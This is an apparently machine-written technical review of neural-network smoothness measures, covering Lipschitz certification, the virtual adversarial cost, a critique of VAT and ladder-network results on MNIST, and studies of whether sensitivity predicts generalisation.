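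A Lipschitz constant L also gives a guarantee about labels. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that no perturbation smaller than the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2 L, can change the classifier's label. For all three linear classifiers, this certified radius is 0.2, the actual distance to the boundary. As *LiST* (2026) notes, dividing the scores by a temperature divides L by the same number, so the radius doesn't change. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, and Brau and colleagues stress that the label may be wrong.

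L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' largest stretches always gives a valid value, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that it can be far too high. Johnson and Rim explain that the product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, on leaving that layer, with the direction the next layer stretches most, which generally isn't the case. For ten layers that each stretch by at most a factor of 2, the product is 1,024, even if no input difference grows that much.

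Exact values are available only for small networks. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes them for a network with fewer than 50 hidden units, which took 5 seconds when each input could vary by 0.1 in either direction and about 6 minutes when it could vary by 1. The exact problem is NP-hard (Xu, 2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*), so computing time can grow very rapidly with network size. Xu's method instead computes strict upper bounds that approach the true local value as the region shrinks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) discusses estimates from randomly sampled gradients, which take less computation but are not guaranteed bounds.

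Another approach is to build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Certifying an image then takes a single forward pass. The table shows results from Hu and colleagues, in per cent, for networks with 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and 2 billion on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any change within the radius.

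| Data set | L2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

One pass through the ImageNet training data took the equivalent of about 18 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors. For a network with L = 1, the formula above limits the virtual adversarial cost to 0.005 at a radius of 0.14 and to 0.25 at a radius of 1, without any search. At the radius of 5 that Shinoda and colleagues used for their MNIST scores, the limit would be 6.25, too high to be informative. The network must also be built this way from the start, so the method can't certify an ordinary VAT or ladder network after training. Brau and colleagues add that standard attention layers, the core of most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and that they know of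 no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A larger majority gives a larger radius within which the vote provably stays the same. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks this method and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the best current options for the L2 norm. But smoothing needs many forward passes per image, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, so it doesn't limit the virtual adversarial cost of the original network.

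### How to check a score

For most networks, then, a useful upper bound is out of reach, and the best available evidence is that several different searches agree. These checks would make a score much more credible:

1. Run the code on a linear classifier, where the answer is known. With weights of length 100, an input 0.2 from the boundary and a radius of 0.3, it should return about 10.
2. Try both signs and more power iterations, as described earlier.
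3. Maximise the divergence with PGD, using at least 100 steps and several restarts, and keep the largest value for each input. Plot the average against the number of steps and restarts to see whether it has levelled off. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) includes a plot of this kind for adversarial error.
4. Repeat the search with the scores divided by 10 and by 100, and repeat part of it in 64-bit arithmetic. Compute the final divergence with the original scores each time.
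5. Run AutoAttack at the same radius and check that the score is at least as high as the changed labels imply. Also try a search without gradients and perturbations computed from other networks. If any of these produces a larger divergence, the main search has failed.
6. Compute the score at several radii. The true maximum can't fall as the radius grows, so a score that falls is wrong. The order of the networks may also change: Scionis and colleagues found that using a different radius from RobustBench's moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under the L2 norm.
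7. Plot the divergence around a few inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this with the loss of a defended network and found a surface so spiky that simple gradient searches had little hope of working.
8. For a small network, compute a local Lipschitz bound and see how far it is above the score.

A stronger search with a hundred steps from each of five starting points takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image, while a single power iteration takes three forward passes and one backward pass. Using a random sample of about 1,000 test images would keep the computation manageable; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024. The sample is only needed to check whether the stronger search changes how the networks compare. If two networks score 0.020 and 0.025 with power iteration,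 and PGD raises the first to 0.030 but leaves the second unchanged, then power iteration ranked them in the wrong order.

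## Does the cost rank training methods as test error does?

Shinoda and colleagues measured the virtual adversarial cost and test error of six semi-supervised methods on MNIST. VAT had the lowest cost of the six and, with 50 labels, the highest test error. This does not clearly show that the cost fails as a score, because VAT was probably trained at the radius used for scoring, and the published costs and test errors come from different training runs.

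### Six ways to train one classifier

Two of the six methods are VAT and the ladder network. The other four are hybrids, which add virtual adversarial perturbations to a ladder network in different places:

- LVAC (ladder with virtual adversarial cost) adds the VAT penalty, computed at the input image, to the ladder network's training loss.
- LVAC-LW (layer-wise) adds such a penalty at the image and at every layer of the classifier. At a hidden layer, the search looks for the small change in that layer's values that alters the output most.
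- LVAN (ladder with virtual adversarial noise) has no extra penalty. It adds the virtual adversarial perturbation to the image along with the ladder network's random noise, and the decoder has to remove both.
- LVAN-LW does the same at every layer.

Shinoda and colleagues used all six methods to train the same classifier, which had five hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 250 and 250 units. The labelled sets had 50, 100 or 1,000 images, with equal numbers of each digit, and all 60,000 training images served as unlabelled data. Each run lasted 250 epochs (passes through the data). They ran each method ten times with 50 labels and five times with each of the larger sets, using the same random seeds, and therefore the same labelled images, for every method.

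To measure smoothness, each method was run three times for 150 epochs and the cost was computed at a radius of 5.0. VAT had the lowest cost. The ladder network's cost was well below that of a supervised baseline, even though ladder training never computes the cost. LVAC had a lower cost than LVAC-LW, and LVAN had a lower cost than LVAN-LW.

Shinoda and colleagues expected the ladder network to be smooth because they interpret its random noise as a way of smoothing every layer. They suggest that the layer-wise hybrids trade some smoothness with respect to the image for smoothness with respect to the hidden layers, which the cost doesn't measure. This is plausible, but they didn't measure smoothness at the hidden layers. Computing the same cost for perturbations of the hidden values would test the idea.

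### Test errors beside the costs

The table shows average test errors in per cent, with standard deviations between runs.

| Labels | VAT | Ladder network | LVAC | LVAC-LW | LVAN | LVAN-LW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.38 ± 2.92 | 1.86 ± 0.43 | 2.42 ± 1.05 | 4.08 ± 3.55 | 1.52 ± 0.20 | 1.42 ± 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.14 ± 0.64 | 1.45 ± 0.36 | 1.65 ± 0.12 | 1.39 ± 0.06 | 1.30 ± 0.09 | 1.25 ± 0.06 |
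| 1,000 | 1.11 ± 0.05 | 1.10 ± 0.05 | 1.28 ± 0.07 | 1.11 ± 0.12 | 1.48 ± 0.03 | 1.51 ± 0.06 |

The paper calls the ± figures standard errors, but Shinoda explains in the thesis that they are sample standard deviations. The standard error of the average would be smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of runs.

Shinoda and colleagues give the costs only in a graph, but their text is enough to order seven pairs of the six methods by cost. For each pair, the next table shows the error of the method with the lower cost minus the error of the method with the higher cost. A positive number means that the smoother method made more mistakes, so the cost ranked the pair wrongly. The ± figures are standard errors of these differences, calculated from the table above.

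| Lower cost | Higher cost | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | Ladder network | +3.52 ± 0.93 | +0.69 ± 0.33 | +0.01 ± 0.03 |
| VAT | LVAC | +2.96 ± 0.98 | +0.49 ± 0.29 | −0.17 ± 0.04 |
| VAT | LVAC-LW | +1.30 ± 1.45 | +0.75 ± 0.29 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |
| VAT | LVAN | +3.86 ± 0.93 | +0.84 ± 0.29 | −0.37 ± 0.03 |
| VAT | LVAN-LW | +3.96 ± 0.92 | +0.89 ± 0.29 | −0.40 ± 0.03 |
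| LVAC | LVAC-LW | −1.66 ± 1.17 | +0.26 ± 0.06 | +0.17 ± 0.06 |
| LVAN | LVAN-LW | +0.10 ± 0.07 | +0.05 ± 0.05 | −0.03 ± 0.03 |

With so few runs, we should only interpret differences of at least two or three standard errors. By that standard, the cost ranks VAT incorrectly against four of the other five methods at 50 labels. The fifth, LVAC-LW, varied too much between runs to judge. At 100 labels the differences are smaller, but most are still the reverse of the cost ranking, and LVAC-LW is clearly more accurate than LVAC despite its higher cost.

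At 1,000 labels, by contrast, VAT is more accurate than LVAC, LVAN and LVAN-LW, as its lower cost would suggest, and about as accurate as the other two. (Shinoda's text gives LVAC-LW an error of 1.48% here, but the tables in both the thesis and the paper give 1.11%.) The errors of LVAN and LVAN-LW are too close to distinguish at any number of labels. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points between them at 50 labels would take about 40 runs of each.

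The comparison between the ladder network and the supervised baseline is also hard to interpret, because "fully supervised" could mean that the baseline learned from only the small labelled set or from all 60,000 labels. Rasmus and colleagues trained a similar network on only the small labelled set and got errors of 21.74% with 100 labels and 5.70% with 1,000. If the baseline was trained that way, the smoother ladder network would also be much more accurate. If the baseline had all 60,000 labels, its error was probably close to the 0.80% they report for that case, and the ladder network would be smoother but less accurate.

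### The radius used for scoring

VAT used a radius of 5.0 for 50 and 100 labels, and 2.5 for 1,000. LVAC and LVAN used about 0.073 for 50 and 100 labels, and 2.52 for 1,000. If the scored networks were trained on 50 or 100 labels, VAT had directly minimised the cost at the scoring radius, while LVAC had minimised it at a radius 68 times smaller. At small radii the penalty's strength is proportional to ε², which would make LVAC's penalty more than 4,000 times weaker. That approximation won't hold at a radius of 5, but the difference is certainly very large.

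A radius of 0.073 is also small compared with the noise that a ladder network already adds. Shinoda set the standard deviation of that noise to 0.3 in every pixel, so its component along any single direction is typically about 0.3, four times the length of the virtual adversarial perturbation. With 50 or 100 labels, then, LVAC and LVAN were close to plain ladder networks, and we can learn little from their scores about what virtual adversarial perturbations do.

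This reasoning assumes the L2 norm, which the thesis gives and which is more plausible, as explained earlier. If the norm were L∞, as stated in the paper, a radius of 0.073 would let every pixel change by that much. The perturbation could then have an L2 length of about 2, which is far from negligible. The code published by Shinoda and colleagues should make it possible to check which norm they used.

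Miyato and colleagues chose the scoring radius in a similar way. Their 2017 paper compares VAT with a baseline on MNIST at a radius of 2.0, the value at which VAT had the lowest validation error. In their earlier paper, they trained and scored VAT at 0.5 on the artificial data, and gave the cost at that radius for each training method, but only for one sample of each data set. VAT was smoother and more accurate than the baseline in these experiments. Taken with the results of Shinoda and colleagues, this means that VAT gets a low cost whether or not it is the most accurate method. We would expect this if the cost mainly reflects what VAT was trained to minimise.

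### Labels, training time and tuning

Neither the text nor the caption of the smoothness experiment gives the number of labels, and the thesis doesn't include the experiment. This is the most serious gap, because VAT is the least accurate of the six methods with 50 labels but ties for second with 1,000 labels. Depending on the number of labels, the same measured costs could be evidence for or against using virtual adversarial cost to rank the methods.

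The scored networks also trained for a shorter time than those in the table of test errors. In the longer runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant for 200 epochs and then fell over the last 50, so a network stopped at epoch 150 of that schedule would still be at the maximum rate. Shinoda and colleagues plotted test errors from the scored runs next to the costs. Those errors are a better comparison than the ones in the table, but three runs are few for a method as variable as VAT with 50 labels. They also don't report how confident the networks were, and the linear examples showed that confidence alone can change the cost by orders of magnitude.

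Shinoda acknowledges that the tuning used only two iterations of an automatic search. The search judged each setting after 25 epochs by its error on 1,000 validation images. If the true error is 1.5%, chance alone moves the measured error on 1,000 images by about 0.4 percentage points, more than most of the differences between the hybrids. The thesis concludes that the results can't be certain without further tuning.

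Some settings also differ in ways unrelated to the methods. For a given number of labels, the ladder network and the hybrids nearly always share the same weights for the decoder's errors. The exception is LVAC-LW with 50 labels, which has round numbers for every setting and a radius of 1.0 at the image, against 0.073 for LVAC. These settings may explain its poor and erratic results with 50 labels. LVAN and LVAN-LW give the cleanest comparison because they share the decoder weights and the image radius at every number of labels and differ only in the perturbations at the hidden layers. However, their test errors are too close to separate.

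VAT may also have done worse in Shinoda's experiments than it should. With 100 labels, Shinoda reports an error of 2.14% for VAT, while Miyato and colleagues report 1.36%. For the ladder network, Shinoda's error is 1.45% and the published error is 1.06%. Shinoda attributes these differences to implementation. VAT is still behind in the published results, but by only 0.30 percentage points, which is less than the ladder network's standard deviation of 0.37.

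VAT does better in a more carefully tuned comparison. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained the same convolutional network with several methods on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. VAT had the lowest error of any single method, 13.86%. Mean Teacher, which trains a network to match the outputs of a running average of its earlier versions, was next at 15.87%. The comparison didn't include ladder networks or report the virtual adversarial cost, but it shows that VAT's last place with 50 labels on MNIST isn't typical of the method.

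### Adversarial errors by norm

Shinoda also attacked the trained networks with the fast gradient method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the classification loss. The step size was 0.3 in each of the three norms. Each cell below gives the adversarial error in per cent for 50, 100 and 1,000 labels.

| Method | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 22.3 / 15.8 / 10.6 | 9.9 / 3.5 / 2.6 | 9.5 / 3.0 / 2.4 |
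| Ladder network | 53.6 / 58.3 / 53.2 | 68.6 / 2.3 / 2.3 | 25.8 / 1.6 / 1.5 |
| LVAC | 49.0 / 48.2 / 36.0 | 3.3 / 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.9 / 1.7 / 1.4 |
| LVAC-LW | 34.0 / 31.3 / 27.3 | 4.1 / 1.9 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 1.4 / 1.2 |
| LVAN | 59.3 / 60.4 / 39.5 | 2.5 / 2.0 / 2.2 | 1.8 / 1.4 / 1.6 |
| LVAN-LW | 55.5 / 59.6 / 42.9 | 2.4 / 1.9 / 2.3 | 1.6 / 1.3 / 1.7 |

These figures come from the thesis. The paper's table swaps the L1 and L2 rows. Its abstract agrees with the thesis, giving 68.6% as the ladder network's error under the L2 norm. The thesis's labels also make more sense because any perturbation with an L1 norm of 0.3 has an L2 norm of at most 0.3. The L2 attack should therefore do more damage, and with these labels it does in 17 of the 18 cases.

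VAT has the lowest error under the L∞ norm at every number of labels. Under the L1 and L2 norms, LVAN-LW is best with 50 or 100 labels and LVAC-LW with 1,000. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the hybrids with a virtual adversarial penalty do relatively well under L∞ because the penalty uses L∞ perturbations, but this conflicts with the thesis.

The size of the perturbations is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation of L2 length 8.4, which is 28 times as long as the L2 attack. The L1 attack is shorter still. As the thesis defines them, the L1 and L2 attacks point in the same direction, so they differ only in length. The columns therefore differ in whether they measure a network's response to large perturbations or to small ones.

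VAT's rank depends heavily on the attack. With 100 labels, the L∞ attack raises VAT's error by 13.6 percentage points over its test error, less than half the rise for any other method. The L2 attack raises it by 1.3 points, the largest rise of the six methods. The same reversal appears with 1,000 labels, where VAT and LVAC had trained at almost the same radius, so the training radius can't fully explain it. These results measure changes of label, not of probability, but they suggest that a cost computed at a radius of 0.3 might not have ranked VAT first.

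The table's L2 result for the ladder network with 50 labels looks wrong. The network mislabels 68.6% of images after an L2 perturbation that changes a typical pixel by about 0.01, but only 53.6% after the far larger L∞ perturbation. With 100 labels, its error under the same L2 attack is 2.3%. LVAN, which differs from the ladder network only by a very small perturbation during training, has an error of 2.5% under that attack with 50 labels. A fault in the ladder network's evaluation seems at least as likely as real fragility. The paper's abstract nevertheless uses the 68.6% figure to show the advantage of LVAN-LW.

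### A later comparison at one radius

Later studies of VAT and similar penalties tend to report errors instead of the cost. Oliver and colleagues, for example, report test errors, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports accuracy under attack for a penalty similar to VAT's. That penalty improved only slightly on training without unlabelled data, while robust self-training, which uses pseudo-labels, did much better.

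*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* comes closer to the comparison we need, though it measures smoothness differently. It compares ten training settings: ordinary training, two penalties on how the loss responds to the input, adversarial training, three versions of robust self-training with labelled data only, and TRADES with three penalty weights. For each test image, a ten-step search seeks the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to input change. This ratio is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The search uses the same L∞ radius for every method.

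In all four experiments, ordinary training gave the least smooth network and TRADES with a weight of 6 gave the smoothest. The table compares these two. Its last column gives the rank correlation between the Lipschitz estimate and test error over all ten settings, calculated from the published results. The correlation would be 1 if smoother networks always had lower test error and −1 if they always had higher test error.

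| Data and network | Ordinary: Lipschitz estimate | Ordinary: test error (%) | TRADES: Lipschitz estimate | TRADES: test error (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller | 67 | 0.80 | 2.9 | 2.46 | −0.44 |
| MNIST, larger | 23 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 426 | 6.19 | 13 | 15.54 | −0.21 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 32,229 | 6.53 | 201 | 11.08 | −0.66 |

Ten settings are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, especially as six of them are variants of two methods, but the results don't suggest that training methods that produce smoother networks are generally more accurate. On MNIST the sign of the correlation changes with the size of the network. The smaller network may not have had the capacity to be both smooth and accurate, since training it using TRADES with a weight of 6 left it with a training error of 2.5%. This TRADES-trained network has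 the smallest generalisation gap of the ten, slightly below zero, but the highest test error, so the gap can't replace test error.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile with the cost as a measure of generalisation. Eight of the ten settings got more than 99.7% of the training images right, so these networks fit the training data about equally well, as the careful version of the claim requires. The least smooth of the eight is the ordinary network, yet it has by far the lowest test error. Two limitations of the comparison may weaken this evidence against the cost. It doesn't report training loss, which could differ even when training accuracy doesn't. The estimates are also too high to come from probabilities, unless the search found its largest ratios very close to the images, so they probably use the scores before the softmax and depend on their scale.

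The result was different when the same study compared networks trained with and without dropout, using five of the training settings on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Dropout lowered the test error in all ten cases and the Lipschitz estimate in seven. A change in smoothness may therefore be more informative within one training method than between methods, but with three exceptions in ten cases, it is not a dependable score.

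### Designing a fair comparison

A better experiment would start with the procedure of Oliver and colleagues, who used one network and one implementation for every method and gave each method, including the supervised baseline, 1,000 trials of automatic tuning. Their tuned baseline had an error of 20.26% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, while an earlier paper had reported 34.85% for its own baseline. They also trained a larger network with stronger regularisation on the 4,000 labelled images alone, and it reached an error of 13.4%, close to the 13.13% of their best semi-supervised method. So if two methods use different networks, the network could easily account for the whole difference in test error.

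A test of this question should use data harder than MNIST and vary the number of labels. It should measure both virtual adversarial cost and test error on each trained network, to avoid having to match results from separate runs. Training for the same number of epochs doesn't mean using the same amount of computation. In Shinoda's experiments, the median epoch took 10 seconds for VAT and 65 for LVAC-LW.

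The comparison should score every network at several radii in the same stated norm, from well below the smallest training radius to above the largest. Training VAT at several radii would also help. If each VAT network scores best near its own training radius, the score mostly measures the training target. The search for the worst perturbation should be stronger than the one VAT uses in training, and no method should have trained on the images used for scoring.

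The comparison should control for the networks' confidence. For each network, one can choose the softmax temperature that gives the lowest loss on validation images, then compute the virtual adversarial cost with and without it. If the temperature changes the ranking of the methods, the cost partly measures confidence. The networks should also have similar training loss, as argued earlier.

Validation sets also have to be large enough to detect the differences between methods. Oliver and colleagues calculate that nearly 20,000 images would guarantee an estimate within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence. Their formula allows for the worst case, and comparing methods on the same images is more precise, but a few hundred images would clearly be too few. Each method also needs enough runs. Using the same seeds for every method, as Shinoda and colleagues did, helps most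 if researchers publish the result for each seed, because readers can then compare the methods run by run.

With only six methods, the rank correlation between cost and test error would have to reach about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Training networks with each method at several strengths would provide more data and show whether the cost tracks test error within a method, between methods or both. The main analysis should leave out VAT and any other method that minimises the cost directly. If a low cost is a sign of good generalisation, ranking ladder networks, dropout, weight decay and random perturbation training by cost should still give the same order as ranking them by test error.

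## Do smoothness measures predict generalisation across many networks?

A comparison of six methods on one easy data set is too narrow to show whether smoother networks usually generalise better. Other researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of networks, but their measures differ from the virtual adversarial cost in ways that can change how the networks rank. Networks that respond less to random changes tend to have smaller generalisation gaps. The evidence is much weaker for changes in the worst direction, which the virtual adversarial cost uses.

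### Small changes in random directions

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks varied in width, depth, type of unit, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the scale of the initial weights. To compare networks that fit the training data equally well, they kept only those that correctly labelled all the training images for CIFAR-10, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100.

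Their measure is the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the pixels, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They averaged this norm over test images. If a tiny random perturbation has length ε in n dimensions, the probabilities move by an average squared distance of ε²/n times the squared norm. The Jacobian norm therefore measures the typical effect of a random perturbation, while the virtual adversarial cost measures the effect of the worst perturbation. The Jacobian norm also has no radius, because it describes only infinitesimal changes, and it uses squared differences in probability instead of the KL divergence.

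The KL divergence gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, so the virtual adversarial cost and the Jacobian norm can disagree about confident networks. For the three linear classifiers described earlier, with weights of length 5, 20 and 100, the Jacobian norms are 1.39, 0.50 and 0.0000003. Their virtual adversarial costs at a radius of 0.1 are 0.026, 0.073 and 0.000045. The first classifier is therefore the most sensitive by the Jacobian norm, but the second is the most sensitive by the virtual adversarial cost.

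In both samples, networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and a smaller experiment showed the same pattern on every image set tested. Novak and colleagues call the relationship strong, but present it as scatter plots without a correlation coefficient. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect, such as whether the training labels were true or random, whether the units were rectified linear or saturating, or whether each update used a small batch or the whole training set. In each comparison, the choice that gave the smaller gap also gave the lower norm.

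A second measure counts how often the network's units switch from one linear piece to another as an image shifts sideways. It did less well, agreeing with the gap in most of the paired comparisons but not across the large samples, because bigger networks have more units that can switch. A measure can therefore agree with the gap when only one setting varies but fail when network size varies too.

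Novak and colleagues also tested whether the norm at a single test image predicts the loss on that image. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. With two labels, this can happen because the norm is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The norm is therefore the same for p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and highest at p = 0.5.

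This suggests another explanation for the main result. The Jacobian norm, averaged over test images, partly reflects how many of them the network is unsure about, and those are the images it is most likely to get wrong. The norm would then be useful for predicting test error without labels, but the result wouldn't show that smoothness improves accuracy. Confidence probably varied widely across the sampled networks, since their training losses differed by many orders of magnitude even among those with no training errors. The norm was also a worse predictor when Novak and colleagues computed it from the scores before the softmax, where high confidence can't shrink it.

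### Random noise and test loss

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about the softmax. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel and measured how much the scores before the softmax changed. They trained convolutional networks of several well-known types and many widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ten runs of each. The logarithm of this sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss.

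The correlation was lower for a set of larger VGG and ResNet networks, which reached up to 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the correlation of four measures with test loss.

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to random noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The two studies probably disagree because Novak and colleagues predicted the gap between training and test accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted test loss. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged but quadruples its sensitivity before the softmax and raises the loss on images it confidently mislabels. Sensitivity and test loss can therefore rise together just because the scores are larger.

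Forouzesh and colleagues checked this on MNIST with two types of network. Sensitivity to noise had a correlation of 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with test error, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. After they adjusted each network's temperature to make its confidence more accurate, the correlation was 0.84 with test loss but only 0.09 with test error, so sensitivity barely predicted test error for these networks.

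There is also a problem with the definition. For each noisy image, Forouzesh and colleagues average the changes in the ten scores, then take the variance of these averages. But adding the same amount to every score has no effect on the probabilities, so this average captures only the part of the change that the softmax ignores. If noise always raised one score by 1 and lowered another by 1, the measured sensitivity would be zero even though the probabilities changed. (Taken literally, the definition would always give zero after the softmax, because ten probabilities always average 0.1. They presumably used another formula for that column.)

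The measure may still work because weights that amplify noise in one score usually amplify it in all of them. If so, it mainly reflects the overall scale of the weights, which varied widely in some of these comparisons. According to Forouzesh and colleagues' formula, if the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, widening the layers of an untrained network with three hidden layers from 100 to 500 units makes it 125 times as sensitive. With initial weights like these, sensitivity before training already predicted test loss after training. A correlation of 0.97 is less impressive when the scale of the weights varies this much, and the 0.65 for VGG and ResNet networks is a better guide to how the measure performs in practice.

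### Networks trained to be smooth

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* differs from both studies in that it estimates the worst case and most of its networks were trained with a method designed to make them smooth or robust. Unlike the virtual adversarial cost, its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant (described in the previous section) uses the L∞ norm and absolute differences in output, and the perturbation that maximises it can be much smaller than the radius.

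The next table adds other methods to the earlier comparison with test error, which covered ordinary training and TRADES, and gives generalisation gaps in percentage points. Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and local linearity regularisation penalises departures of the loss from a straight line near the input. Robust self-training here adds the loss on adversarially perturbed images to the ordinary loss. Robust self-training and TRADES were each run with several penalty weights, and the table shows the results for a weight of 1 for robust self-training and 6 for TRADES.

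| Method | CIFAR-10: Lipschitz estimate | CIFAR-10: gap | MNIST, smaller network: Lipschitz estimate | MNIST, smaller network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 426 | 6.2 | 67 | 0.80 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 95 | 8.6 | 30 | 0.57 |
| Gradient regularisation | 29 | 14.2 | 26 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 0.67 |
| Robust self-training | 23 | 15.3 | 11 | 0.69 |
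| TRADES | 13 | 14.5 | 2.9 | −0.04 |

The paper concludes that the three methods producing the smoothest networks (adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES) also have large generalisation gaps. This is broadly true on CIFAR-10, although gradient regularisation has nearly the same gap as TRADES. On MNIST, however, the smoothest network has the smallest gap.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, makes it possible to compare the data sets. For every pair of networks, check whether the one with the higher Lipschitz estimate also has the larger gap. Then

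$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so 1 means that the two rankings are identical and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. (The rank correlations given earlier for these settings are Spearman's, which use the differences between ranks and tend to be further from zero.) Calculated from the published results for all ten settings, τ is 0.67 for the smaller MNIST network, 0.49 for the larger one, 0.00 for SVHN, 0.02 for Restricted ImageNet and −0.29 for CIFAR-10.

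Across ten networks, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.25, and each setting here had only one run. Only the MNIST correlation for the smaller network is clearly different from zero, and its sign fits the view that smoother networks generalise better. Even there, heavy TRADES penalties shrank the gap partly by raising the training error. These results don't support a rule that smoother networks have either larger or smaller gaps.

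### Are image classes far enough apart?

The same paper argues that smoothness need not reduce accuracy, because images with different labels are far apart. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. In SVHN, the distance is about three times the radius, after removing three duplicate or unreadable images.

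If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After such a perturbation, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label doesn't change. The distances also change smoothly, since a perturbation can't change any of them by more than its own size. The example from Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy and robustness conflict, doesn't meet the separation condition because its two classes overlap.

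The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but building it requires knowing every possible image of each class. In the same paper, networks trained on the test images reached 100% accuracy and 99.99% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary network types can therefore represent a function that is smooth and accurate on these images, but this doesn't show that training can find one from the training images alone.

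Separation is also weak evidence of generalisation. With random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the true labels. The smallest distance was 0.125, four times the usual radius. A smooth classifier could therefore also fit the random labels perfectly, although nobody could predict the random label of a new image. The images are separated mostly because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they depict.

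### How rank correlation can mislead

Studies with many networks can still give the wrong impression if the networks fall into groups. Suppose there are twelve networks, three at each of four depths, and a measure ranks the depths correctly but reverses the order of the three networks at each depth. Of the 66 pairs, 54 agree and 12 disagree, so Kendall's τ is 0.64. Yet anyone using the measure to choose between two networks of the same depth would always pick the worse one. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes this limitation of Kendall's τ, which doesn't distinguish between the settings that vary.

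The CIFAR-10 results above have a milder form of the problem. The two least smooth networks, from ordinary training and local linearity regularisation, have by far the smallest gaps. Removing them changes τ from −0.29 to 0.14. The apparent conflict between smoothness and generalisation comes entirely from pairs that include at least one of these two networks.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues designed a study to reduce such effects. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeats and a version on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Besides the overall τ, they calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting.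 They averaged these values over the groups for each setting, then over the seven settings. A measure based only on a network's depth would have an overall τ of 0.36 but an average of 0.11.

Training also stopped when the loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss itself could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even the small differences in loss that remained had a τ of 0.15 with the gap.

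The table shows some of their results. The first two rows measure how much one can change the weights, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. The last row is the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, to show how well a nearly perfect measure would do.

| Measure | Overall τ | Average τ when one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the worst change of weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
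| Sensitivity to random changes of weights | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Bound from the layers' largest stretches | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap with noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

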